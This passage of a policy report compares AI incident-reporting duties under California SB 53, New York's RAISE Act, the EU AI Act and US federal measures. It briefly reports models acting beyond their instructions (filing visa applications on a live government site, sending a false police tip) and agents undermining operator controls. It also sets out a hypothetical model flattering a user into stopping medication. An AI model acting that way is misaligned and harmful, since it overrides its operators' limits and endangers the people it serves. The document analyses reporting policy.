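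SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard instead, if that standard is about as strict as California's or stricter.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The president's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Unlike the state laws, this demand had no published definition, deadline or fine.

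Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that undermine its operator's controls. The guidance leaves out incidents caused mainly by an attacker's instructions, which excludes most jailbreaks. The task force's remit is wider and includes them.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the government restricted Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. In it, he directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

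Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists three tasks for the clearinghouse: coordinating scanning so that participants don't duplicate each other's work, finding and confirming vulnerabilities, and deciding which repairs and patches should go out first. All three concern flaws in ordinary software, including those that AI tools find. Jailbreaks seem to be outside its scope, because a jailbreak isn't a flaw in such software and has no patch to distribute. The clearinghouse could still handle a bug that a jailbroken model found in a water company's control system.

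*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, complained that the order covers how to benchmark the vulnerabilities machines find but not how they will reach defenders. The order does make someone responsible for distributing patches, so the complaint is about a lack of detail, which Davis Wright Tremaine also noted. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted that the order does not require safety tests and instead asks developers for voluntary access to their models.

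### Three failures and the duties they trigger

Suppose a large developer's model exceeds both compute thresholds and is on sale in California, New York and the EU. In the first case, a stranger posts a universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer questions about weapons, and nobody knows of a victim. In the second, the model flatters a user into stopping their medication, and the user ends up in intensive care. In the third, a researcher privately reports a bypass that works on one kind of coding request.

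| Failure | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027 | AI Act, Article 55 | AI Act, Article 73 | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak, no known victim | No duty, because nobody has been hurt and the model deceived nobody | No duty until it contributes to serious harm | No duty | The task force wants to hear about it |
| Flattery that leads to harm | Almost certainly no duty | Probably a duty, once the developer connects the harm to the model | No duty, since a general chatbot isn't usually high-risk | No clear duty |
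| Narrow bypass, reported privately | No duty | No duty | No duty | No clear duty |

The jailbreak could do the most damage of the three, but no binding law requires the developer to report it to a regulator until someone uses it to cause harm, even if the developer knows that thousands of people have the technique.

The American laws don't cover flattery for a different reason. Flattery can injure someone, but it involves no weapon, no crime by the model and no escape from control. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so a lawyer might argue that the phrase covers a model that causes injury by behaving in ways its developer never wanted. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would make almost any harmful answer a critical safety incident. CalMatters (2025) reported that critics also fault the law for leaving out disinformation and discrimination.

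Under the EU rule, a developer must learn of harm before it can report it. The patient may never tell the company, and the hospital may not know that a chatbot was involved. The case of the pharmacy whose chatbot recommended adult doses for toddlers is harder still, because the pharmacy didn't train the model. Article 55 applies to the model's developer, which may not learn of the complaint unless the pharmacy passes it on.

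Nobody has to report a narrow bypass, which seems reasonable given how many minor ones exist. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 was arguably a narrow bypass. Anthropic has since promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, but no law requires it to.

### For and against compulsory reporting

A regulator that hears from every developer can notice problems that each developer takes for a fluke. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, other developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. There were probably earlier incidents whose disclosure could have prompted the same search. Arnold and Llerena add that while reporting is voluntary, companies that report face more scrutiny than those that don't. Requiring every company to report would reduce that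 disadvantage.

Regulators would learn more if the duty covered near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts an event as an incident if it could have caused harm but didn't, a definition that would plausibly include the posted universal jailbreak. GovAI also wants developers to report near misses, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to act before these proposals could bind anyone.

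A rule requiring developers to report near misses needs a threshold. Without one, 0DIN's catalogue alone could have led to 130 reports about Claude Opus 4.7, and the few that mattered would have been hard to find among them. The law could require reports only above a certain severity grade, but that would give developers another reason to grade their own failures low.

Compulsory reporting can also discourage companies from looking hard for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on what a risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company gains by doing a weak one or none. Deadlines that start at discovery have the same weakness, because a company that finds a problem later can report it later. Hoefer describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September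 and told the police in early October. It could have met a 15-day limit counted from discovery, even though the police had had the false tip for more than two months.

Rules can partly correct for this. The EU code requires companies to monitor outside sources, and SB 53 bars them from punishing employees who handle these risks for warning the attorney general of a serious danger. Both rules help only if someone at the company has looked at the evidence.

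Companies that do report may write as little as they can. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time could be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement", so a company can easily comply without explaining much.

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the AI policy think tank IAPS proposes protecting companies from legal liability arising from what they report. GovAI suggests trialing such protections. The White House task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

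TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* explains that American aviation's confidential reports go to NASA rather than the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the reporter's identity, and the FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days. These protections don't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. The same limit would make sense for AI. A company that reports a dangerous jailbreak before anyone uses it would avoid a fine, but a company whose chatbot put someone in hospital would still face the consequences even if it reported the incident.

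Users may learn nothing from even a full and honest report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, aggregated information, in a yearly report first due on 1 January 2027. The legislature reasoned that details could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That justifies withholding a working jailbreak, but not the name of the model or the fact that it failed. A yearly count of incidents at unnamed companies does little to help a parent decide whether a child should use a particular chatbot.

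Secrecy also prevents outsiders from helping. Arnold and Llerena say outside experts, including staff at OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach. Those experts could ask them only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had chosen to disclose the breach.
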